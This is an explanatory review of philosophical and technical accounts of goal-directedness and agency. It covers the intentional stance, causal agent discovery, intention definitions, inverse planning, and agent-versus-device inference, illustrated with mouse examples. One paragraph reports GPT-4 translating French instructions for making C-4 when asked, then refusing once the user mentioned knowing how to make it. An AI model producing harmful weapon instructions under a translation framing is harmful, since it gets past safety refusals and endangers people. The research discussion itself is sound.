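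In that example, the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p*, and the cheese is on the right with probability *q*. The experimenter can set either probability to 0.5 to cut a causal link. If *p* = 0.5, the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up, and

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = 0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$$

whatever *q* is. A mouse that chooses its direction for the sake of the result should then stop adjusting when the cheese moves. A mouse that turns towards cheese by reflex would keep adjusting, although turning no longer achieves anything.

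If *q* = 0.5 instead, the mouse's position makes no difference to whether it gets cheese. It should then stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the mouse can't be responding to changes in *q* for the sake of something else. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the mouse values getting the cheese.

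Their main theorem concerns *game graphs*, which are diagrams of which variables agents decide, which they value and which belong to the same agent. If five assumptions hold, their procedure recovers the correct graph from experiments:

- Each agent's decisions and the things it values form a single connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Agents always choose the best available policy, whatever the experimenter changes.
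- If several policies are equally good, an agent chooses between them in a fixed order, so that it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

No real mouse always chooses the best policy. The procedure can still find a mouse's decisions under weaker conditions, mainly that the mouse cares enough about the outcome to change its policy and can respond to the experiment. But the procedure may then also misidentify other things as decisions.

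The assumption about separate groups fails in some ordinary situations. If a robot helps a person and both value the same outcome, the procedure merges them into one agent. It can also miss an agent that can affect what it values only by influencing another agent's policy.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the model records the mouse's position but not whether it gets cheese, the procedure will label position as what the mouse values. The experiments can't reveal a goal that is missing from the list of variables.

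How long the system has to adapt also matters. Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a reinforcement learning policy as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but they generally don't count the trained policy, which stays fixed after training. Similarly, some of the rats with a habit adapted only over the longer timescale: they kept pressing in a brief test without food, but pressed less once the pellets returned and they could learn from the consequences.

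### Intention and guaranteed outcomes

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's intended outcomes as the effects that are its reasons for acting. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its act if another act would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money without it, but he still would if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed without it. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

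Suppose cheese is worth 3 units to the mouse and the effort of pressing the lever subtracts 1, so pressing is worth 2 overall and resting is worth 0. If the experimenter guarantees the cheese, resting is worth 3 and the mouse would rest, so it intended to get the cheese when it pressed. The lever also clicks, but if the experimenter guarantees only the click, resting is still worth 0 and the mouse would still press, so it didn't intend the click.

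An agent may have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose pressing still costs 1 unit, but produces cheese worth 2 units and warmth worth 2. Pressing is then worth 3. With only the cheese guaranteed, resting is worth 2, and the mouse should keep pressing. With both guaranteed, resting is worth 4. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that makes the alternative at least as good:

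$$E_{\pi}[U] \le E_{\hat{\pi}}[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as under } \pi]$$

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ is an alternative and *Y* is the set of outcomes. In the example, *Y* contains both cheese and warmth. An observer who had supplied only free cheese could have wrongly concluded that the mouse didn't care about it. The drawback is that this takes many tests, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every relevant set is infeasible in practice.

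Under this definition, an agent also doesn't intend outcomes it believes it can't affect. If a faulty hatch sometimes drops cheese whatever the mouse does, the mouse doesn't intend to get cheese on those occasions, however much it likes cheese. Ward and colleagues criticise an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner for allowing agents to intend outcomes they can't influence.

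An outside observer usually doesn't know the agent's utilities or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. The observer fixes a set of outcomes at the values the agent's original policy would have produced, and checks whether the agent then changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set would have had the same effect, the agent intended those outcomes. Their main theorem is that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention, and if it prefers its original policy to an alternative only when the original is strictly better. The second condition handles ties. Without it, a mouse that found pressing effortless might keep pressing after the cheese was guaranteed, even though it had been pressing only for cheese.

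The requirement to choose the best policy is much more demanding, and without it the behavioural definition can lead to badly mistaken conclusions about goals. Consider a mouse that freezes whenever something falls into its cage. If free cheese drops in, the mouse will stop pressing the lever, and the observer will conclude that it was pressing for cheese, even though a pebble would have had the same effect. Like the nervous tennis player, the mouse changed what it was doing, but not in order to achieve anything.

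A similar problem arose when Ward and colleagues tried their definition on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. By the behavioural definition, the model had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, because it changed its response once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A further test would be to mention C-4 while saying that the user doesn't know how to make it. If the model still refuses, the mention of C-4 explains the change better than the guaranteed outcome does.

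## The intentional stance: goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The dispositional accounts start from how a system would act under various conditions, whereas Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from somebody who wants to predict what it will do. If assuming that a mouse wants cheese reliably predicts its behaviour, including in new mazes, then on his view the mouse wants cheese. He writes mostly about beliefs but gives the same account of desires and goals.

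### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to know its next move. You could measure the state of every circuit and use the laws of physics to calculate what happens next. Dennett calls this the *physical stance*. It should always work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation before the game was over.

If you take the *design stance*, you ignore the circuits and assume that the computer will work as its designers intended. Somebody who has read the program can predict the computer's move by following the instructions on paper. People similarly predict when an alarm clock will ring without checking whether it has a spring or a battery. The design stance fails if the machine is faulty or far colder than it was designed to be, and then you have to go back to physics.

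If you take the *intentional stance*, you treat the chess computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and you work out its best move. You might predict that it won't take your knight because it would then lose a rook. Often several moves look equally good, so you can't be sure which it will choose. But Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position are worth considering. If there are 36 legal moves, narrowing them to six improves your chance of guessing right from 1 in 36 to 1 in 6.

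The higher stances are easier to use but riskier. If a bug makes the program sacrifice its queen for nothing, somebody who expects a sensible move won't predict the blunder, though they could have by tracing the program.

### From beliefs and desires to an act

To apply the intentional stance to a mouse, the observer first assumes that the mouse is rational, then works out what it ought to believe, given where it has been. Dennett's rule is to attribute to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A mouse that has explored a maze should know which arm the cheese is in, but the observer has no reason to suppose that it knows how many bricks are in the wall.

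The observer then works out what the mouse ought to want. For people, Dennett starts with basic desires such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the person believes is the best way to achieve these. A mouse that hasn't eaten since yesterday should want food, and if it knows the cheese is in the left arm, it should want to get there. Finally, the observer asks what a rational animal with these beliefs and desires would do, and predicts that the mouse will run left.

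False beliefs need a special explanation. Suppose the observer moves the cheese to the right arm while the mouse is asleep in its nest and can't smell the difference. The mouse has no way to know about the move, so the observer should still predict that it will run left. Dennett holds that false beliefs like this one grow out of true ones. The mouse is right that the cheese was on the left earlier, and wrong only about where it is now. Dennett similarly starts by assuming perfect rationality, then revises the assumption downwards when the system turns out to be forgetful or confused.

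The strategy works on a surprising range of things. People design better traps by thinking about what an animal knows and wants to avoid. An electrician once gave Dennett useful advice for protecting a water pump by telling him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best.

### Whether prediction is all there is to it

Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. He therefore declines to separate things that really have beliefs and desires, such as mice, from things like lightning that we only treat as if they had them. On his view, having a particular belief means that the belief occurs in the most predictive interpretation of the system. Likewise, the mouse wants cheese if the most predictive interpretation of the mouse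 includes wanting cheese.

Dennett accepts that, on this view, people differ from thermostats only in degree, but he thinks the difference is enormous. We might grant a thermostat half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But nothing in its organisation ties it to heat, so somebody could connect the same device to a water tank or a train to regulate the water level or the speed instead.

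Suppose engineers give the thermostat a camera that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. The device then becomes much harder to use for another job without extensive changes. Each addition rules out some interpretations of its states, until only one is left in practice. So although Dennett's criterion concerns only prediction, a system needs a complicated inner organisation to meet it in a rich way. This may also explain why it is easier to say what a mouse wants than what a thermostat wants. A mouse finds food by sight, smell and memory and gets to it by running, climbing or gnawing, and few goals other than food would fit all of this behaviour.

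Another worry is that beliefs and desires would then exist only for observers who need them. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from the movements of our particles. They would never need to think of us as having beliefs or desires, so perhaps we would have none from their point of view.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers on the phone. If they don't see that countless other finger movements would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, a Martian could predict every step a mouse takes towards some cheese, and even calculate what it would do if a particular door were shut, without noticing that all these different paths end at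 the cheese.

### Patterns that are really there

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains more exactly what makes such a pattern real. He describes pictures of 900 dots in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones, except where a random process has changed a dot's colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture has a pattern, it can be transmitted in fewer bits, for example by stating the rule and then listing the exceptions.

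The saving depends on how much noise there is. If each dot is wrong with probability *p*, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 900 × *H(p)* bits on average, where *H* is the measure of uncertainty used earlier for the mouse's choices:

| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits for the exceptions | Bits for the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 900 |
| 25% | 730 | 900 |
| 50% | 900 | 900 |

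Stating the rule takes a few more bits. By this test, there is still a pattern with 25% noise, but with 50% the rule saves no bits. A shorter description can exist without anyone having thought of it, which is why Dennett regards patterns as objective even though an observer needs the right point of view to notice them.

Suppose an observer has a record of 1,000 runs in which a mouse went left or right, and knows where the cheese was each time. Listing the mouse's choices takes 1,000 bits. If the mouse went to the cheese on 90% of runs, "it wants the cheese" plus a list of exceptions takes about 470 bits. However, "it walks towards the smell of cheese" would save just as many bits without mentioning a goal. Attributing a goal gives a shorter description only when the record also includes what the mouse did at walls, at levers and on ice, because one goal can then replace several separate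 rules.

Dennett takes an example from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game runs on a grid of cells, each either on or off, and one rule determines what happens at every step. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Nothing is hidden or random, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the game perfectly.

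Roughly 10¹³ cells could nevertheless be arranged to work as a general-purpose computer running a chess program. Somebody who recognised the chess program could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. They would occasionally be wrong, for instance if the program played badly or stray debris broke the machine. But it would be odd to call the pattern imaginary when using it saves so much calculation. The example also suggests that a system can be trying to reach checkmate even though the physics of its world is complete without the concept of trying.

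### The lectern and the rescued ascription

Dennett considers the objection that if being predictable from beliefs and desires is enough for something to have goals, then everything has them, even a lectern. We could say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

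He replies that the intentional stance doesn't help us predict anything new about the lectern. We already knew that it would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to match. With a mouse or a chess computer, assuming a goal lets us predict things we couldn't easily have predicted otherwise.

If somebody pushes the lectern into a corner and it wants to be at its old spot, it should try to get back. When it doesn't, a defender of the ascription could say that it now believes the corner is the centre of the world. The same defence works for any system, because beliefs and desires predict behaviour only in combination. If a mouse runs away from cheese, one can still insist that it wants the cheese but thinks the cheese is in the other direction. If it had just seen the cheese, perhaps it thought it was looking in a mirror. It seems that no behaviour could ever refute the ascription of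 a goal.

Dennett thinks an interpretation can still be shown to be wrong if defending it takes more and more far-fetched assumptions. His example is somebody who claims that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded because she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and who then has to explain why she imagined that, and so on. Under the compression test, each added assumption makes the description longer, and an ascription that needs a new belief for every run is no shorter than a list of the runs.

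Adding a belief to an explanation can be reasonable if it leads to new predictions. When the observer secretly moves the cheese and the mouse runs to the old place, one false belief explains the run and also predicts that the mouse will change course once it smells the cheese elsewhere. The mirror story is testable too, since removing all reflective surfaces should end the mistake. It becomes a mere excuse for the original explanation only if the mistake continues and its defender responds with yet another story.

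### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table, which its programmers have filled in advance with a sensible response to every possible conversation up to some length. The machine might talk exactly like an intelligent person, so the intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as it predicts a person's, but it seems absurd to say that the machine has thoughts or wants anything.

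One reply draws on Dennett's observation that making a system slightly more capable can multiply the complexity of its design, a problem engineers call combinatorial explosion. Suppose a mouse could tell apart only ten situations at each step. A table covering every sequence of 50 steps would need 10⁵⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Any system of reasonable size that behaves as flexibly as a mouse must therefore use a more compact method. So if observers can predict a real system's behaviour well across many situations, that is evidence that the system uses something more than a table.

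But Block meant his example to show that such a table is conceivable, and the reply doesn't dispute that. Anyone who holds that reliable prediction is all there is to having beliefs and desires seems bound to say that the machine has them. The alternative is to add a condition about what goes on inside, as those who think goals are inner representations do. The example is less of a problem for a claim about goals alone. The table's behaviour, like that of the tic-tac-toe player that looks up its moves, may be directed at an outcome because its programmers chose each entry to bring that outcome about, even if looking up an entry involves no thought.

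### Starting without a list of likely goals

Some AI safety researchers object that the intentional stance works only if you already know which goals a system is likely to have. An observer can assume that a hungry mouse wants food and safety. But a neural network with a trillion parameters has no biological needs, and its goals may not resemble a mouse's or a person's, so the rule of attributing the desires a system ought to have gives very little guidance.

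One answer is that goals have a special structure. For instance, they can be stated briefly, so there are far fewer goals than possible policies, and an observer can try the simpler ones first. But a goal that is brief in the network's terms might be very long in ours. An observer of an unfamiliar system therefore has to rely more on swaps, obstacles and similar tests, and less on assumptions about what it would naturally want.

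A related worry in the same debate is that a goal ascription may fail in very different settings, even if it has predicted a system's behaviour in every setting so far. Its past success gives limited grounds for expecting it to work there, because that success doesn't explain why it works. A defender of the intentional stance can demand that a good ascription also predict behaviour in new settings. But we can be confident in advance that it will only if we have some idea of how the system's mechanism or training produces its behaviour.

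### Explaining acts without attributing beliefs

The *teleological stance* that Gergely and Csibra attribute to infants is less demanding, because the observer assumes only that an act is an efficient way to reach its outcome given the physical constraints. Knowing any two of the act, the outcome and the constraints then helps the observer infer the third. If a mouse curves around an empty-looking spot on its way to some cheese, there may be a glass wall there. If the wall and the cheese are both visible, the observer can predict the curve. The infants who expected a circle to go straight once its obstacle was gone were apparently reasoning this way.

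The teleological stance uses the constraints of the actual world, so it gives the wrong prediction when an agent is mistaken. If the observer secretly moves the cheese to the right arm, the teleological stance predicts that the mouse will go right, because that is now the efficient route. The intentional stance correctly predicts that the mouse will go left, where it still believes the cheese to be. Psychologists test children's grasp of this difference with a story about two dolls, in which Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and Anne moves it to another box. Young children tend to say that Sally will look where the marble is now.

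McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, ask whether somebody with no intuitions about minds would have a reason to invent either form of reasoning. Their imaginary "ultra-scientist" understands physics but has no concept of looking for something, so she doesn't understand the question of where Sally will look. If you ask her instead which box the Sally object will move towards, she says she hasn't made enough observations to tell.

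She then studies an unfamiliar blob, one centimetre across, on a floor beneath two chutes that are 10 cm apart. A ball rolls down a rugged surface and falls out of one of the chutes within five seconds. In over 90% of trials, the blob is directly under the correct chute by the time the ball falls out. It never exceeds a certain speed. The scientist records only where the blob starts, where it finishes and its maximum speed, and wants to predict which half of the floor it will be on after three seconds.

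Suppose the blob's maximum speed is 1.5 cm per second, and the line dividing the floor is midway between the chutes, 5 cm from each. If the blob will be under the left chute after five seconds, then after three seconds it has two seconds left and can be at most 3 cm from that chute, so it must be at least 2 cm to the left of the line. The scientist has used where the blob will end up to predict what it will do before then, without knowing how it works. McGregor and Chrisley call this *temporal interpolation*, and regard it as a version of the teleological stance.

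The scientist doesn't have to assume that the blob is rational or efficient, so her reasoning is more basic than that of Gergely and Csibra's infants. For the same reason, her reasoning doesn't distinguish agents from other things. She could also predict the motion of a marble in a bowl from the fact that it always ends up at the bottom.

To arrive at something like belief, the scientist has to consider what can affect the system. If the cheese is moved secretly and no light, sound or smell from the move has reached the mouse, the move can't influence which way the mouse runs, so she can't expect it to end up at the cheese. She can do better by predicting the run that would have ended at the cheese if nobody had moved it. McGregor and Chrisley suggest that this imagined world, where the cheese stays put, plays the part of the mouse's belief, and the outcome in it plays the part of the mouse's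 goal. She has no reason to imagine such a world for the marble, because it always rolls according to the actual slope.

### Which systems fit a belief-and-goal description

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the intentional stance. It assumes that the observer knows a system's whole policy, including how the system would respond to inputs it has never received. The observer then describes an imaginary environment that takes in the system's actions and returns the system's sensory inputs. At each step the environment also produces a success or failure signal that the system can't see. The system's goal is to achieve success at least once.

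This imaginary environment, called a *teleo-environment*, represents what the system believes about the world and what it wants. It can be very different from the system's real surroundings. The observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system if the system's policy is optimal in that environment, meaning no other policy is more likely to succeed there.

Every system has such a description, whether or not it is an agent, because we can always choose an environment in which success is certain whatever the system does. Every policy is optimal in that environment, so the description fits but gives no information about the system. A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy meets this requirement for some teleo-environment exactly when the policy is deterministic.

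To see why random policies fail, take the mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Let *a* be its probability of success if it moves towards the cheese in the imaginary environment, and *b* its probability of success if it moves away. Overall, it succeeds with probability

$$0.8a + 0.2b$$

If *a* is greater than *b*, the agent would do better by always moving towards the cheese, and if *b* is greater, by always moving away. If they are equal, every policy is optimal, including the 0.8 policy.

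For a deterministic system, the observer can invent an environment in which only the system's actual behaviour is optimal. Suppose a mouse always runs in clockwise circles. In the invented environment, each clockwise step brings success with probability one half, but a single wrong step makes any later success impossible. A mouse that makes its first mistake after *n* correct steps succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, while one that never makes a mistake is certain to succeed eventually, so circling is the only optimal policy.

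The lectern also passes this test because it always stays put, but the mouse fails because it only usually goes to the cheese. So neither having a belief-and-goal description nor being uniquely specified by one distinguishes agents from other things. McGregor and colleagues describe the result as a kind of no-go theorem for attempts to recognise agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something.

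The result is less damaging to Dennett, who requires an ascription to be useful for prediction. Nobody could write down the circling mouse's environment without already knowing that it circles, so the description is no more help in predicting behaviour than the lectern's supposed desire. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which attributions are more natural or useful, and suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what a system can remember or compute.

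Such limits can also change which policies are optimal. Suppose a mouse with no memory runs past two identical openings, the first leading to a trap and the second to cheese. If it always turns, it goes into the trap, and if it never turns, it misses the cheese. If it turns with probability *p* each time, it gets the cheese with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of one quarter when *p* is one half. The mouse's only optimal policy is therefore random, which could not happen if it had a memory.

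### When two ascriptions predict equally well

Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Suppose each makes 100 predictions and gets 90 right. They are both right 85 times and both wrong five times, and each is right five times when the other is wrong. They may disagree about trivial matters, such as whether Ella will order steak or lobster, or serious ones, such as whether she will take her own life. If neither can find a pattern in the failures that would help improve the predictions, each treats those failures as noise.

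On Dennett's view, there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs and desires. Both patterns are in her behaviour, and the choice between them depends on what an observer finds practical. He still considers it an objective fact that these two interpretations work and that most others don't.

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought such ties were harmless. A temperature of 32 degrees Fahrenheit is the same as 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody infers from the two scales that temperature isn't real. Dennett objects that the two scales always give equivalent readings, whereas Brown and Jones sometimes expect Ella to do different things.

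The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain. If he is right, there is a fact about what Ella wants even if her behaviour fits both interpretations, and in principle somebody could find it by examining her brain. Dennett thinks the brain might contain nothing that matches either interpretation. A bird's wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and a brain could produce roughly rational behaviour in a similar way. Fodor may be right, but the success of the intentional stance doesn't establish his view.

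Millhouse (2021), whose position is in between, finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to the reality of these patterns, and proposes asking how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a particular pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program should be able to translate between the two. When two ascriptions predict equally well, this test could favour the one that needs a much shorter program, although the lengths may not differ.

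More observation would break many apparent ties between interpretations. For the bird that only ever wounds its victims, it could help to see what happens with slower prey before deciding whether the bird is trying to kill them. Dennett thinks the possibility of radically different interpretations with equal support is practically negligible for people, because people do so many different things. He compares this to breaking a code, where a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. Observing a mouse only in a two-armed maze is more like having a very short message to decode.

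Some ties remain however much we observe, because a difference in belief can exactly offset a difference in desire. McGregor and colleagues give an abstract example that can be adapted to a mouse that wants at least one piece of cheese to fall into its nest. Its first press of a lever delivers cheese with probability 0.9. If cheese falls, only the left-hand lever will deliver a second piece, and if it doesn't, only the right-hand lever will deliver any. The mouse can't see whether cheese fell, but it should press the right-hand lever next, because the left-hand one works only if there is already cheese in the nest.

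One observer could say that the mouse believes the right lever is the working one and wants cheese from it. Another could say that it believes the left lever is probably the working one but has no use for a second piece of cheese. Both ascriptions predict the same press. A realist will say that at most one of them is true of the mouse, and might look for evidence in how long it hesitates or what kinds of mistakes it makes, which the formal framework leaves out. If both ascriptions also predicted the same hesitation and mistakes, the realist would have to explain what in the mouse's brain makes it care about only the first piece, while on Dennett's view there would be nothing left to explain.

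## Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

When two goals predict a mouse's behaviour equally well, seeing more of the same behaviour won't help an observer choose between them. But often one goal predicts the behaviour better, and the observer can calculate by how much.

The usual method is Bayes' rule. The observer multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed behaviour if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the observer gives equal probability to three hypotheses about a mouse in a two-armed maze: it wants the cheese and goes to it with probability 0.9, it prefers the left and goes left with probability 0.9, or it moves at random.

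The cheese is on the left, and the mouse turns left five times. A mouse that wanted the cheese and a mouse that preferred the left would each do this with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. A mouse moving at random would do it with probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. The observer then moves the cheese to the right, and the mouse turns right twice.

| | Wants the cheese | Prefers the left | Moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
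| Before any runs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After five left turns, cheese on the left | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| After two more runs, both to the right, cheese on the right | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Two runs after the cheese had moved were enough to distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of going left, which fifty more left turns in the original maze could not have done. So before collecting more data, the observer should look for a change to the maze for which the remaining hypotheses predict different behaviour.

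The result also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. The two right turns multiply the odds in favour of cheese by 81. An observer who initially thought a preference for the left was 100 times as likely as a preference for cheese would still slightly favour the left, and would need a third such run to change their mind.

The 0.97 is the probability that the mouse wants cheese, assuming that one of the three hypotheses on the list is true. If the observer adds the hypothesis that the mouse follows anything yellow, and the cheese is yellow, the cheese and yellow hypotheses end up at 0.49 each.

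### Inverse planning

The example simply assumed that a mouse that wants cheese follows it 90% of the time. In a larger maze, the observer has to work out what a mouse with a given goal would do at every junction. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, do this with a model of how an agent plans its route. They then use Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the route to the goal:

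$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, maze}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, maze}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{maze})$$

In their model, an agent receives a penalty of 1 for each straight step, √2 for each diagonal step and 1 for standing still, until it reaches its goal. As in their earlier model, it usually takes the route with the smallest total penalty, and a parameter β controls how reliably it does so.

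The model can infer only the kinds of goal it includes. In the simplest version, the agent has one fixed destination, so the model can explain a large detour only by assuming that the agent is careless. Another version lets the agent change its goal after any step, and a third lets it visit somewhere else on the way. Baker and colleagues compared these three versions with a rule of thumb that the goal is probably whatever the agent last moved towards.

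Suppose a mouse is in a corridor with cheese at the left end and seeds at the right end. At each step, it moves towards its current goal with probability 0.9. It takes four steps left and then two steps right. The table gives the probability that its goal is now the seeds.

| What the observer assumes | After the first step right | After the second step right |
|---|---|---|
| The goal never changes | 0.001 | 0.01 |
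| The goal has a 10% chance of changing after each step | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Only the latest step matters | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An observer who assumes the mouse never changes its goal treats the two steps right as mistakes, while one who considers only the latest step changes their answer every time the mouse stumbles. A compromise is to assume that the mouse occasionally changes its goal. One step back then makes the observer doubt their answer, and a second mostly convinces them that the goal has changed.

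Baker and colleagues tested which version best matches how people infer goals. They showed 16 people animations of an "alien" moving around a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three possible destinations and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. The animations covered 36 combinations of path, wall and destinations, and stopped at various points, giving 99 clips. After each clip, people picked the most likely goal and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale.

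The version with changing goals matched the average ratings best, with β at 2.0 and a probability of 0.25 that the alien would change its goal after any given step. It also reproduced some fairly subtle judgements, such as those about a destination behind the wall. When the wall was solid, the alien had to walk around it to get there, and people thought this destination about as likely as another one further up. When the wall had a gap and the alien still walked around, people thought the destination behind the wall much less likely, even before the alien had passed the wall, because it could have taken the short cut through the gap.

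This is good evidence that people interpret movement by considering what would have been efficient, but weaker evidence that their inferences are correct. The experimenters drew every path towards a single destination, so no alien ever changed its goal. Yet the best-fitting model had a one in four chance of a change at each step, a number that describes the people watching. Baker and colleagues also chose both numbers to fit the ratings. They had done the same in the earlier experiment with a mouse that kept passing through an unmarked spot, where they used a curve with two adjustable settings to convert the model's odds into eight average ratings.

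The experimenters had also told people that each alien was intelligent and heading for one of the marked destinations, so nobody had to decide whether the moving circle had a goal.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to address that earlier question. It compares describing a system as a *device*, by specifying how it responds to each input, with describing it as an *agent*, by specifying what it is trying to achieve and working out its behaviour from that. The paper's three examples come from Dennett. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat the room when it is cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go is easier to describe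 as wanting to win, even if it looks only at the current position and has no plan, because describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers.

Given a record of what the system did, and equal probabilities for the two kinds of description beforehand, the probability that it is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

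Each term on the right is an average over many particular agents or devices, so the observer must decide how likely each one is. Orseau and colleagues discuss a very general choice, the Solomonoff prior, which gives a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ. This prior favours simple descriptions, but no computer can calculate it exactly. It also limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent, because adding a planning program to a description of an agent turns it into a description of a device. The device description is therefore longer by at most the length of that program.

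Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalises slow computations. This makes devices that plan internally less likely, but it doesn't penalise agent descriptions for their planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest correcting for this by counting the length of each goal twice. That may be sensible, but it shows how much the answer can depend on choices unrelated to the system.

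The experiments used simpler priors. A triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the agent model, the triangle had one of four equally likely goals, each to reach a different balloon, and its rate of mistakes was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under the device model, it chose its move based on what was directly in front of it and which way it had last moved. It could face six things and had four possible last moves, giving 24 situations. With one fixed response to each situation, there are 4²⁴, or more than 10¹⁴, different devices, and the method also covers devices whose responses are partly random.

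The table shows how well each kind of description predicted the triangle's moves. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the description assigned to the whole path, so lower is better. A difference of 1 means that the path was about 2.7 times as probable under the better description.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Probability that it is an agent |
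|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Almost 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Almost 0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The inefficient path is the most encouraging result, because an observer who required efficiency would have missed the goal. The triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed to reach the balloon, but the balloon was so hard to reach that a device reacting only to its immediate surroundings was unlikely to get there.

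The agent score also depends on which goals the model allows. The triangle that switched goals had an agent score of 30.3 under a model that allows goals to change, an idea Orseau and colleagues took from the work on inverse planning. With a fixed goal, its agent score was 92.1, and the same path would have looked like the work of a device. Similarly, the triangle that turned at walls might have wanted to avoid them, but the list of possible goals contained only balloons. Orseau and colleagues think the simple rule "turn right at a wall" explains its movements better anyway. They may be right, but their results don't show this because they never scored avoiding walls as a goal.

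The random path shows another limitation. The method gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, although neither description predicts the path well. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than both. The method divides probability only between agents and devices, so one of them has to get the higher probability even when both predict the path worse than guessing.

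Finally, the simulator let the experimenter dictate every move. The triangle had no mechanism of its own, and so no goal that could have explained its path. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective, and they ask which description makes more sense to a given observer. The last column of the table therefore does not give the probability that something inside the triangle was representing a balloon.

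### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues define a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour better than chance. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness.

The difficulty is that a goal doesn't by itself predict how often the system will succeed. A mouse that wants cheese may get it every time or only slightly more often than a random one. For every possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as it can be. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse actually does:

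$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} E_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

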